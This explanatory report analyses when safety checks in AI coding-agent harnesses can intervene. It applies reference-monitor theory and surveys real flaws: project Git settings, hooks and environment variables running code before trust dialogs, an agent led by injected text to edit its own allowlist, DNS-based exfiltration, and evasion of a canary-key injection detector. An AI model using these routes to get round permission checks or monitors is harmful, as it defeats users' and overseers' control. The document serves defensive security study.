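# Where in an agent pipeline a safety check can actually intervene

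## What happens, in order, when an agent runs a task?

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program that carries out the model's requests. An agent can respond to a failing test by opening the files, editing the code and running the test again, whereas a chatbot would give advice. Agents can also send email, query databases and operate web browsers.

An agent can do damage by deleting the wrong files, publishing a password or sending an unwanted message. Safety checks such as dialogs, filters, permission rules and operating-system restrictions act at different moments. A check can prevent a harm only if it finishes before the harm occurs, covers every path to it, and examines the same thing the agent then uses. The order of events therefore matters, and a session begins well before the model receives any input.

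### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, says that without tools, the model Claude "can only respond with text". The harness, the program around the model, does everything else. It loads configuration, builds prompts, runs tools and applies permissions. Claude Code is the harness for Claude.

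*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding harnesses, describes an agent as "a model plus a harness". The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, takes about 100 lines of Python. Its loop sends a list of messages to the model, runs whatever commands come back, appends the output to the list and starts again. For safety it has little more than limits on cost, steps and running time, plus an optional confirmation mode. Its developers report scores on a standard programming benchmark in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size, though the models and dates differ. Evidently an agent does not need safety machinery to work, and developers who add it choose where it goes.

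The model interacts with the outside world through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "run this command" or "send this email", that the harness carries out. A side effect is any change outside the model's context (the text the model is working from), such as a new file, a new process, or an outgoing message. After the model writes a tool call, the call has no side effects until the harness runs it.

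Most harnesses also accept extensions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that harnesses use to find and call external tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, and Anthropic's *Glossary* notes that a local server runs as a process that Claude Code starts. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a harness loads to teach the model a task. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set event, such as session start or just before a tool call, regardless of what the model is doing. Skills, hooks and MCP server definitions can all live inside a project folder, so a developer who copies a stranger's project may also copy its extensions.

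### One session as a timeline

Suppose a developer opens a project in a coding agent and types "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's documentation. Harnesses differ, and some swap or merge neighbouring steps, but a typical session runs as follows.

1. **Start the program.** The user launches the harness in a folder. The model has received nothing.
2. **Read settings.** The harness collects its configuration. Claude Code combines an organisation's managed policy, command-line options, the user's own files and files inside the project.
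3. **Inspect the folder.** The harness looks for a code repository, instruction files and extensions. This can involve running other programs, such as the version-control tool Git. Because Git can execute hooks of its own that a folder contains, the timing matters: according to Anthropic, Claude Code waits for the user's trust before it uses Git to examine a project's local settings file.
4. **Ask the trust question.** The harness asks whether the user trusts the folder's contents. Claude Code's dialog lists the permissions that the project would grant itself, so the harness has to read those settings before the user answers, and it applies them only afterwards. Project rules that merely restrict the agent take effect without any answer.
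5. **Start tool servers.** The harness launches local MCP servers and connects to remote ones. Hooks set for session start also run around this point.
6. **Load tool and skill descriptions.** The harness gathers what the model will need to know about its tools. Claude Code starts with names and short descriptions, and fetches the full text of a skill or tool definition on demand.
7. **Fill the prompt template.** The user's request arrives, and the harness combines it with standing instructions, project instructions and the conversation so far. Claude Code inserts the project's instruction file as a user message. Some templates also contain placeholders that the harness fills by running a command.
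8. **Call the model.** The harness sends the finished prompt, and the model returns text that may contain one or more tool calls. Here the first is a request to run the test suite.
9. **Parse the tool call.** The harness extracts the tool's name and arguments. Pi, another harness in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, discards every tool call in a response that hit the length limit, because a truncated argument can pass validation with its end missing.
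10. **Check permission.** The harness compares the call with its rules, runs any hooks set to fire before a tool call, and asks the user if the rules require it.
11. **Execute.** The harness runs the command, edits the file or contacts the remote service.
12. **Return the result.** The harness adds the output to the model's context.
13. **Repeat.** The harness goes back to step 8. In the example the model next asks to read the error output, find and open the relevant source files, edit the code and run the tests again. The turn ends when a response contains no tool call.

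Published diagrams of agents often show only the later steps. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage loop, starting at about step 6, in which the harness assembles the context, the model plans, the harness authorizes and then executes the action, and the result updates the context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) calls the earlier work "scaffolding" and uses "harness" only for what happens once the user's messages arrive. In Bui's agent, OpenDev, the program loads skills first, then secondary agents, then the main agent, because the main agent's list of tools depends on what the earlier phases found. Barbaste and colleagues use "harness" for the whole program, which is more useful for questions of timing because the same program acts in both phases.

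Some startup work can happen later in a session. If a user moves a running Claude Code session to an unfamiliar folder, the harness asks whether they trust the folder. If they accept, the harness activates that folder's hooks, skills and permission rules. The harness also returns to step 7 when the user invokes a skill mid-session.

### Where the familiar safeguards act

| Safeguard | What it is | Where it acts |
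|---|---|---|
| Trust dialog | A question, when a folder first opens, about whether the user trusts its contents | Step 4 |
| Guardrail | A filter or classifier that judges text going into or coming out of the model | Just before or after step 8; on tool results, at step 12 |
| Trained refusal | The model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests | Step 8 |
| Permission rule | A setting that allows a kind of tool call, forbids it or makes the harness ask | Step 10, sometimes step 6 |
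| Human approval | The user's yes or no to a particular action | Step 10 |
| Sandbox | Operating-system limits on the files and network that a running command can reach | Step 11 |
| Remote authorization | A remote service's own check on whether the account making a request may do so | Step 11, at the service's end |
| Audit log | A record of actions and decisions for later investigation | Mostly after steps 10 and 11 |

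Users easily mistake an instruction to the model for a permission rule. A line in a project file telling the agent never to touch the production database enters the prompt at step 7 and influences what the model writes at step 8, whereas a permission rule acts on the tool call itself. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls the project-file line a preference and the rule a control. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code enforces the rules, not the model. The harness checks for a matching "deny" rule first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match, so a narrow "allow" rule cannot override a broad "deny" rule. A rule that denies an entire tool also takes effect earlier, because the harness removes the tool from the model's context so that it isn't available to call.

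Hooks can also serve as safeguards. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes one event just before a tool call, when a hook can block the call, and another just after the call succeeds. A script that inspects commands could run at either event, but it can block a command only at the first.

The reviewer at step 10 can be a model instead of a person. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in "auto" mode, in which a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Anthropic strips tool results from the classifier's input so that hostile text in a web page cannot reach it directly, and runs a second detector over the tool results as a guardrail at step 12. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable reviewer for commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it fails closed, blocking the action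 when it times out or returns a malformed answer.

The sandbox applies after permission is settled. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the mode determines whether the harness prompts for approval before an action, and the sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not a local MCP server from step 5.

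Some actions take effect outside the agent's machine. When an agent sends a message through an email provider, the provider checks the request's credentials, usually without any information about what led the agent to make it. Claude Code can restore files from copies it saves before editing them, but Anthropic warns that it cannot undo changes to remote databases or deployments this way. After an email is sent, the audit log helps an investigator reconstruct what happened but cannot recall the message.

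A given agent may not have the whole set. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed the mechanism in 205, found it absent in 83 and could not settle the remaining 112. About half of the confirmed mechanisms were off until a user turned them on. The trust question is sometimes missing too. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, the feature is disabled by default in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Claude Code never shows its trust dialog in non-interactive runs, the kind that scripts and automated build systems use.

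### Side effects before the model has read anything

The model first reads something at step 8. By then the harness may have run Git while inspecting the folder, started MCP servers, executed session-start hooks and filled placeholders in the prompt with the output of commands. Each of these starts a process on the user's machine, and a process can change files or open network connections. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) demonstrated that in both Codex and Claude Code, once the user had trusted a project, its code ran before the user typed anything, with no response from the model and no approval of a shell command.

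Suppose a developer trusts a project that contains a skill for writing release notes. The skill's text should include a command that the harness runs to fill in a list of recent changes, but whoever wrote the skill has substituted one that sends the developer's saved passwords to an outside server. When the developer invokes the skill, the harness runs the command, puts the output into the prompt and then calls the model. The model recognises the theft and refuses to continue, but the command has already sent the passwords.

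The refusal is correct, and it comes too late. The command ran at step 7, while the harness was still building the prompt, and the model could refuse only at step 8. A model with better judgment would refuse just as late, and the passwords would be just as gone. Datadog's researchers had described this ordering in earlier work on skills, where commands inside a skill could run before the model saw the finished text. To prevent the theft, a check would have to act on the command before the harness ran it. (Computer security has a name for a check that a program can neither skip nor tamper with, and that is small enough to verify: a reference monitor.)

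Refusal works better against actions that begin with the model. If the model declines to write a tool call at step 8, the harness has nothing to parse at step 9 or execute at step 11. Refusal is still only one defence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separates what someone persuades a model to decide from what then reaches the operating system. A well-behaved model can still cause harm if nothing around it limits its actions. If an attacker does fool the model, the harness can still stop the attack by blocking the resulting call.

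In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a project file, to redirect the model. The hidden text can enter with the project's instructions at step 7 or with a tool result at step 12.

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error occurs when something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. For example, a user might approve a script at step 10, and another process might rewrite it before step 11. Rashidi sees the same kind of race in a now-patched Claude Code flaw that let project code run before the user accepted the trust dialog.

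A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority for them. An agent with access to the developer's email becomes one if it follows an instruction on a web page to forward a private message. At step 11, the email provider receives valid credentials and a well-formed request.

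## What must hold for a check to be unavoidable?

A check ran in each of the last two examples, the script that changed after approval and the email sent because of instructions on a web page, but it didn't prevent the harm. Computer scientists worked out most of what else a check needs from the 1970s onwards, while studying how people could safely share a computer with programs that might be hostile.

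### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs. Keeping outsiders away does not stop such a user, so the defence has to act where the system controls how programs run.

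Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind it may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. A working version has to meet three requirements:

- No program can tamper with it.
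- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson argued that if designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The size limit matters because only a complete analysis can show that the mechanism works in every case. Penetration testing is a poor substitute, because a team that fails to break in still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

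Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so some accesses escaped the check. The supervisor didn't qualify as the check either, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

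Similarly, an agent harness's permission rules cover the model's tool calls but not the harness's own startup work. By Anderson's argument, the startup code is also part of the security mechanism and must be small enough to verify.

### Complete mediation and safe defaults

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection. They considered complete mediation the main foundation. It requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers easily overlook. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing an earlier decision, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

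Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They argued that this makes designers' mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user will soon be refused and complain. In a system that allows access by default, nobody may notice a missing prohibition, because ordinary users have no reason to try what it should have forbidden.

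Saltzer and Schroeder also considered recording break-ins instead of preventing them. They compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the papers but will damage the cabinet, so the owner finds out. They noted that computers rarely provide such evidence, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record. An agent's audit log has the same weakness if the agent can write to it.

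### Which policies can a monitor enforce?

Even a monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements cannot enforce every policy. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out a limit for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Write σ for a run of the program, meaning the sequence of steps it takes. A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if three things are true:

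1. The policy judges each run σ on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a finite run is unacceptable, every continuation of it is unacceptable too.
3. If σ is unacceptable, it becomes so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that some bad thing never happens. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. In the second state, it allows anything except sending, and if the program tries to send a message, the monitor halts the program before it can.

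Some important goals are not safety properties. Suppose a policy requires that every user eventually get access to a printer. Any unfinished run might still satisfy the policy, so the monitor never reaches a step at which it should intervene. Information-flow policies, which limit what an observer can infer about a secret, fail the first condition. Whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the program would have produced had the secret been different, and the monitor observes only the actual run. A designer can enforce a stricter policy instead. For example, forbidding all messages after a file is read stops the program from leaking the file by message, but also blocks harmless messages.

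The stricter policy also requires the monitor to recognise every way of sending. Schneider warned that some might be obvious and "others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a monitor can observe some events that it cannot stop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. One policy in the paper forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the policy by blocking the login. Another policy requires the system to fulfill each request within three time units. The monitor cannot enforce this one, because the violation occurs when the clock ticks, which it can only observe. Similarly, a hook that runs after a tool call can observe the call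 but cannot prevent it.

Later researchers studied gentler responses than halting the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, modelled monitors that can also suppress or insert single actions while the program continues. They required that a monitor's output always obey the policy and that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed it.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that, even with its extra powers, an editing monitor can enforce only safety properties if the program may take its actions in any order and the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it considers the next. Once the monitor has altered a suspicious beginning, it cannot pass the run through unchanged if later steps make it acceptable. They also noted that interactive programs usually need this step-by-step treatment, because an action has to return a value before the program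 can continue. An agent's loop works the same way, since the model generally needs the result of one tool call to choose the next.

A monitor can do more when actions can be delayed. Two years later, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a monitor that simulates a series of actions, holds them back, and releases them once the whole series proves valid. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. A harness could do this with file edits by making them in a temporary copy of the project. It could not hold back an email whose reply the agent needs, because the message has to be sent before anyone can answer it. The monitor has to decide whether to allow actions like that before they happen.

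### Six conditions

These texts, together with research on TOCTOU errors and confused deputies, yield six conditions a check must meet to reliably prevent harm. No single source lists all six, so the grouping is this report's own.

1. **Order.** The check reaches its decision before the effect begins, and without a decision there is no effect. The second half applies Saltzer and Schroeder's safe default to a check that crashes or times out.
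2. **Coverage.** Every path to the effect passes the check, including paths that the harness takes during start-up.
3. **Binding.** The harness uses exactly what the check examined. A TOCTOU error breaks this condition, and so can a remembered approval.
4. **Authority.** The check takes into account whose request the action serves. Anderson already tied a program's permissions to the user "on whose behalf" it runs, and the confused deputy, which Norm Hardy named in 1988, shows what happens when a program loses track of this.
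5. **Tamper resistance.** Whatever the check judges cannot alter the check or its policy.
6. **Information.** The check can see what separates a safe action from an unsafe one. A filter that cannot open an encrypted attachment, for instance, has to treat harmless and harmful contents alike.

The list omits Anderson's size limit because keeping a mechanism small lets people verify that it meets the other conditions but does not in itself make it safer.

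### Mediation as a property of traces

Mediation is a check's standing between a request and its side effect. The first four conditions describe it, and a short formula can express them. A trace is a list of events in the order in which they happen:

σ = e₁ e₂ … eₙ

Here σ is the whole trace, eᵢ is the event at position i, and n is the number of events. The formula uses two kinds of event:

- allow(p, a, c) means that the check finishes and approves action a, with content c, for party p.
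- eff(p, a, c) means that a side effect governed by the policy begins. It carries out action a with content c, and it serves the request of party p.

The party p is a person or organisation, the action a includes its target (such as "email Ben"), and c is the exact content. A trace satisfies mediation, written M(σ), under this condition:

**M(σ): for every j, p, a and c, if eⱼ = eff(p, a, c), then there is some i < j with eᵢ = allow(p, a, c).**

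The condition i < j expresses order, and "for every j" expresses coverage. Binding requires a and c to match in the two events, and authority requires p to match. If a check times out, the trace contains no "allow" event, so the effect must not occur.

M(σ) is a safety property in Schneider's sense because each trace can be judged separately, an unapproved effect violates the property at a definite position in the trace, and no later approval can undo the violation. A monitor can therefore enforce mediation if it can identify p, a and c, recognise every governed effect, and stop each one before it begins.

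The formula does not require approvals to be correct, so a check that approved everything would satisfy it. For its approvals to be useful, the check must also resist tampering and have the information it needs to decide. The formula also lets one approval cover the same email sent twice. For actions such as payments, a designer would want a stricter version in which each approval works only once.

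Suppose Ana asks an agent to email her report to Ben, and the policy forbids sending passwords. The email tool is the agent's only route to the outside, and only an administrator can change the check or its policy. The events are:

1. Ana makes the request.
2. The model writes a tool call to email the report.
3. The harness reads the report and saves a copy, c, which contains no password.
4. The check reads c and returns allow(Ana, email Ben, c).
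5. Another program on the machine rewrites the report. The new version, c′, contains a password.
6. The harness sends the email.

The outcome depends on what the harness sends at event 6. In the first trace it sends the saved copy, but in the second it reopens the file and sends the new version.

| Condition | Harness sends c | Harness sends c′ |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Holds: the decision comes at event 4, before the email leaves | Holds: the timing is the same |
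| Coverage | Holds: the only route out passes the check | Holds: the route is the same |
| Binding | Holds: the harness sends what the check read | **Fails:** the check read c, and the harness sends c′ |
| Authority | Holds: Ana asked for an email to Ben | Holds: the request is still Ana's |
| Tamper resistance | Holds: neither the agent nor the other program can alter the check | Holds: the other program altered only the report |
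| Information | Holds: the check could read all of c | Holds at event 4, though the check never received c′ |

The first trace satisfies M(σ), but the second does not, because it contains eff(Ana, email Ben, c′) and no approval of c′. A more capable check at event 4 would also have approved c, since c was harmless. The harness has to send the copy that the check approved, or check the new version before sending it.

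### Carrying the conditions over to agents

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue for applying these principles to agents in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. They value training that makes models harder to fool, but say from experience with older systems that strengthening one component is rarely enough. A robust system also has enforcement points at several layers, and those points behave the same way every time.

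Christodorescu and colleagues support the argument with eleven attacks on real agents, matching each to the principles it violated. For example, Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without approval. Hidden instructions could lead it to add commands to that list, violating tamper resistance. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any change.

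In another case, Claude Code required approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for a common network diagnostic tool that looks up internet addresses. An attacker could hide stolen data in the lookups. This is Schneider's problem of an overlooked way to send data. It also shows a limit of safe defaults, which protect against a command that nobody considered but not against one that somebody approved by mistake.

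Christodorescu and colleagues find a breach of secure information flow in all eleven cases. A monitor cannot enforce information-flow policies exactly, so a harness has to enforce a stricter policy that also blocks some legitimate work. With a language model, it can block a lot of legitimate work. Security systems often track secrets by labeling data and following the labels through a program. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which of a model's inputs influenced a given output, so the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. Before long every piece of data carries every label, and the harness can no longer use the labels to tell secret data from the rest.

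Choosing where to put the check is also harder than in an operating system, where programs reach files and devices through a well-defined interface. A browser agent's tool calls may be only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. The agent's actions on a site produce these messages whatever it clicks, and a rule about the messages can refer to posting or deleting.

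Authority is the hardest part of Anderson's design to carry over to agents. The design assumed that the system had already identified every user. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, but an agent has no comparably reliable record of where an instruction in its context came from. The harness can't solve this by ignoring everything its user didn't write, because some of that text, such as tool documentation, is supposed to change what the agent does.

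### Can a trained model be the reference monitor?

A model that refuses harmful requests fits Anderson's definition of a reference monitor badly. It cannot cover side effects that occur before the harness calls it. It is also hard to protect from tampering, because the text it judges enters the same context as the instructions for judging it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a detector with this weakness. Its developers ask a second model to return a secret key while it reads suspicious text, and treat a missing key as a sign that the text has taken control. The detector was nearly perfect against existing attacks. But the key and the suspicious text share one context, so an attacker who knows the method can make the model both return the key and follow the hidden instructions.

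Verification is a further obstacle. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program always enforces a rule, but Christodorescu and colleagues see no way to prove this of a language model. They imagine a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by searching for inputs that the model misjudges.

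Fixed rules cannot judge meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Developers cannot write these rules in advance, because the task is defined only by the user's request. Something has to interpret that request, and a language model can do so. Christodorescu and colleagues also suggest that a model might use its broad knowledge to work out whether completing a task would cause a security failure, but they leave open when to treat the model as a program and when to treat it as a fallible person.

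Both arguments can be right if the harness and the model do different jobs. Ordinary code can ensure that no effect begins without a decision, that the decision applies to the exact content, and that the agent cannot edit the policy. A model can then make the decision. It will still make mistakes, but an attacker has to fool it rather than bypass it. Progent, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues review, works roughly this way. It enforces rules on individual tool calls, and a person or a language model can write the rules. In one reported result, it cut the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker's intended effect occurred, from 41.2% to 2.2%.

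Dividing the labour does not prevent tampering if the model writes or updates rules after reading untrusted material, because an attacker may then influence the rules themselves. Developers can keep such material away from the deciding model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's classifier, but the model then has less evidence about where an action came from.

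## What can run before the user has sent a prompt?

For most users, the trust dialog is the first safety check of a session. A developer who opens a stranger's project in a coding agent should be able to decline to trust it before any of its code runs. Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly found agents that ran project code before showing the dialog.

During startup, the harness has no permission to run anything from the project until the user accepts, so any project code that runs before then has bypassed the check. Between acceptance and the first prompt, the harness does have permission, but people disagree about how much that permission covers.

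### How a question to Git can start a program

Many coding agents start by running Git to find which branch the project is on and which files have changed, because the model will need this information. Every Git project keeps its own settings in a hidden folder, and one of those settings can name a helper program that speeds Git up by reporting changed files. Whoever prepared the project folder can therefore choose a program that Git runs when it refreshes its record of the project, before it returns the results to the harness.

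Suppose a client sends a developer a project as a zip file, with a hostile program named in that setting. The developer unzips it and starts the agent. The harness queries Git, Git starts the program, and then the trust dialog appears. The developer can still decline, but the program has already run with the developer's own permissions. A sandbox for the model's commands does not contain it either, because the harness started Git itself. OpenAI's description of this flaw in its agent Codex, reproduced in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), confirms that the helper ran outside the command sandbox and without approval, and could read, change or delete the user's files. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue.)

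An ordinary Git clone, the usual way to copy a project from a website, does not copy the original's local settings. The attack therefore works only if the project arrives as a folder of files, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) lists everyday cases, including a contractor's handover and a job applicant's coding exercise.

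Code editors had the same problem earlier. According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), Microsoft fixed it in VS Code in 2021 by running no Git operations until the user trusts the folder, and JetBrains later did the same. Developers of coding agents then reintroduced the flaw by building programs that queried Git on opening a folder.

### Claude Code's early commands

Claude Code's history shows how hard it is to remove such commands from a startup sequence. An early version checked the version number of Yarn, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, before showing the trust dialog. Yarn loaded the project's configuration during this check, and according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), that configuration could make Yarn run code from the project. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.39.

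Another startup command included the email address from the user's Git settings. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-59041*, a maliciously written address could make Claude Code run other code before the user accepted the dialog. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.105. In version 1.0.111, it fixed a bug in the dialog itself that also let a project's code run before the user had accepted, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

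All of these flaws broke the order condition because the effect came before the decision. Each fix corrected the order of one step and left the rest of the startup sequence unchanged.

Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at the code-analysis company Sonar, then logged every file that Claude Code opened and every command it ran before the dialog appeared. The log included a request for Git's status, which could start the helper program described above. In version 2.0.34, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from making that request before the dialog. But Nizry reports in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands without the user's approval.

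Removing one command was not enough because the danger lay in the project's Git settings, which other Git commands also read. Nizry's first two attempts to exploit the remaining commands failed only because of how Claude Code happened to call Git. It captured Git's output as text instead of showing it in a terminal, and it requested the names of changed files but not their contents, so Git did not start the programs that would have displayed them. The third attempt worked by using a different setting, which made Git run a program specified by the project while listing past changes.

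Nizry also found a route that did not involve Git. A project can include a settings file for Claude Code, and some of those settings run commands. One names a script that supplies the user's access key, and others define hooks. Claude Code ran both the script and the hooks before the dialog. An ordinary clone includes this file, so an attacker using this route did not have to send an archive.

The coverage condition failed here because several paths to the project's code bypassed the dialog. By version 2.0.71, in December 2025, Anthropic had closed all the paths that Nizry reported. Nizry recommends waiting until the user accepts the dialog before running any commands or loading potentially dangerous settings, and says Anthropic's later patches do this.

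### A project that could switch off the question

A harness can fail at this stage even if it runs nothing early. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes a case in Claude Code, which determined the permission mode from both the project's and the user's settings files before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. A project could therefore select the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and Claude Code would then skip the trust dialog as well. The user would start work in a permissive session without having agreed to it.

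This is a failure of tamper resistance, since the project under judgment could switch off the check. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.53.

Ignoring all the project's settings until the user answers would go too far, because the dialog uses them. The fix should target the settings that can affect whether the dialog appears. If the project's permission mode took effect only after the user answered, as its other grants of permission do, only settings from outside the project, such as the user's own or an organisation's, could turn the dialog off.

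### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026 the security firm Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents. In each, a project's Git settings named a command that the agent ran on the developer's machine. Four of the eight were still open at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

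Cursor's developers had patched their agent, though paddo found no advisory for it. The table shows the other seven flaws, using Manifold's retest on 1 September and the public vulnerability records.

| Agent | When the project's program could run | Patch status |
|---|---|---|
| goose | After the user asked for a code review, before any call to the model | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex | While the harness collected information about the repository | Fixed in 0.131.0 (command line) and in newer desktop versions |
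| Claude Code, startup | Before the user accepted the trust dialog | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Before the user accepted the trust dialog | Open in 2.1.252 on 1 September |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust dialog | Open in 0.21.0 on 1 September; a later source-code change fixes it |
| Qwen Code | Before the user logged in | Open in 0.22.3 on 1 September |
| Grok Build | On the user's first keystroke | Open in 1.0.13 on 1 September |

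Accounts conflict on when the Hermes Agent flaw takes effect. The table uses Manifold's timing, as reported by The Hacker News, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-71963* (2026) the user first has to send a message, which would put the flaw just after the startup period. For goose, OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) confirms that the command needed no prompt, model call, tool approval or trust question.

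Vendors closed five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates, paddo notes, so other researchers had been finding the same vulnerabilities independently. A week after the disclosure, Heaton knew of no attack that had used them.

GitSpawn also showed that a later release can undo a fix. In version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, Anthropic stopped requesting Git's status before the dialog, but Manifold found the same startup behaviour in version 2.1.193, released the following June. A log like Nizry's, made automatically before every release, would reveal any program that starts before the user answers.

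### Holding Git back, or disarming it

One fix, used by VS Code, is to keep Git from running until the user trusts the folder. Another is to let Git run early but override the dangerous settings on every call. grith, a company that sells a security product for coding agents, tested the override against a hostile project. Git ran the planted program both with its normal settings and with a protection its developers had introduced in 2022, but not when grith blanked the helper setting for that call. paddo ran a similar test on Claude Code 2.1.259 in a non-interactive session, and the planted program didn't run there either.

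The weakness of overriding, paddo argues, is that developers have to do it for every setting that can start a program, everywhere the harness calls Git. Claude Code's cloud review feature called Git without overriding one such setting, which Manifold has not named. OpenAI published three vulnerability records for Codex on the day of the GitSpawn disclosure, each for a different Git feature. One of them, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590*, concerns a setting that controls where Git looks for its hooks. The repair to Hermes Agent had to cover seven parts of the program that called Git automatically, according to HOL's *CVE-2026-71963*.

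Delaying Git until the user accepts the dialog protects against dangerous settings that nobody has discovered yet. But that protection ends once the user accepts, as a developer who wants to work will. In a non-interactive run, Claude Code never shows the dialog, so there is no answer to wait for. Overriding dangerous settings still works in both situations, so a well-designed harness would use overrides as well as delaying Git. Its developers could also send all Git calls through one function, so that new features get the overrides automatically. This would apply, on a modest scale, Anderson's argument for a small mechanism that handles every access.

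When the Cursor editor loaded a project, it looked for the Git program in several places, including the project folder. A cloned project could therefore supply its own "Git" for the editor to run, and overriding the real Git's settings would not have helped. The security firm Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025, and The Hacker News (2026) found no patch when Mindgard published the details seven months later. No check covered this path. The obvious fix is to look for Git only outside the project.

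The other flaw was in a feature of Cursor's command-line agent that gives the agent a separate copy of the project, to keep it away from the developer's working files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, a cloned project could run any command before Cursor asked whether the user trusted it, and outside the sandbox even if the user had switched the sandbox on. Cursor's developers corrected the order within three days of Manifold's report, then closed the report as "informative", a label for findings with no security impact.

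### After the user accepts

Once the user accepts, the harness can apply the project's settings, some of which start programs. Datadog Security Labs looked for ways to run a project's code at this point without hooks, because developers and vendors had begun to watch those.

In Codex, the researchers used a local tool server. A project's configuration can define an MCP server and the program to start for it. Codex started that program as soon as the user trusted the project, even if the model never called any of the server's tools. Codex asks the user to review a project's hooks separately and records the exact definition the user approved. It started the tool server without this review, although the server runs on the developer's machine just as a hook does. OpenAI could fix this gap by applying the same review to tool servers.

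In Claude Code, Datadog used environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. One of these variables lists the folders where the computer looks for programs. A trusted project could put one of its own folders first, so that Claude Code's routine startup call to Git ran a program from the project instead. Datadog's program then passed the request to the real Git, and the session continued normally.

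Calling Git by its full path would close that route. But other variables affect other programs, and Datadog's researchers argue that a list of forbidden names will always be incomplete because any program can treat a variable as something to run. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of safe defaults, the harness could instead let a project set only a short list of variables and ignore the rest.

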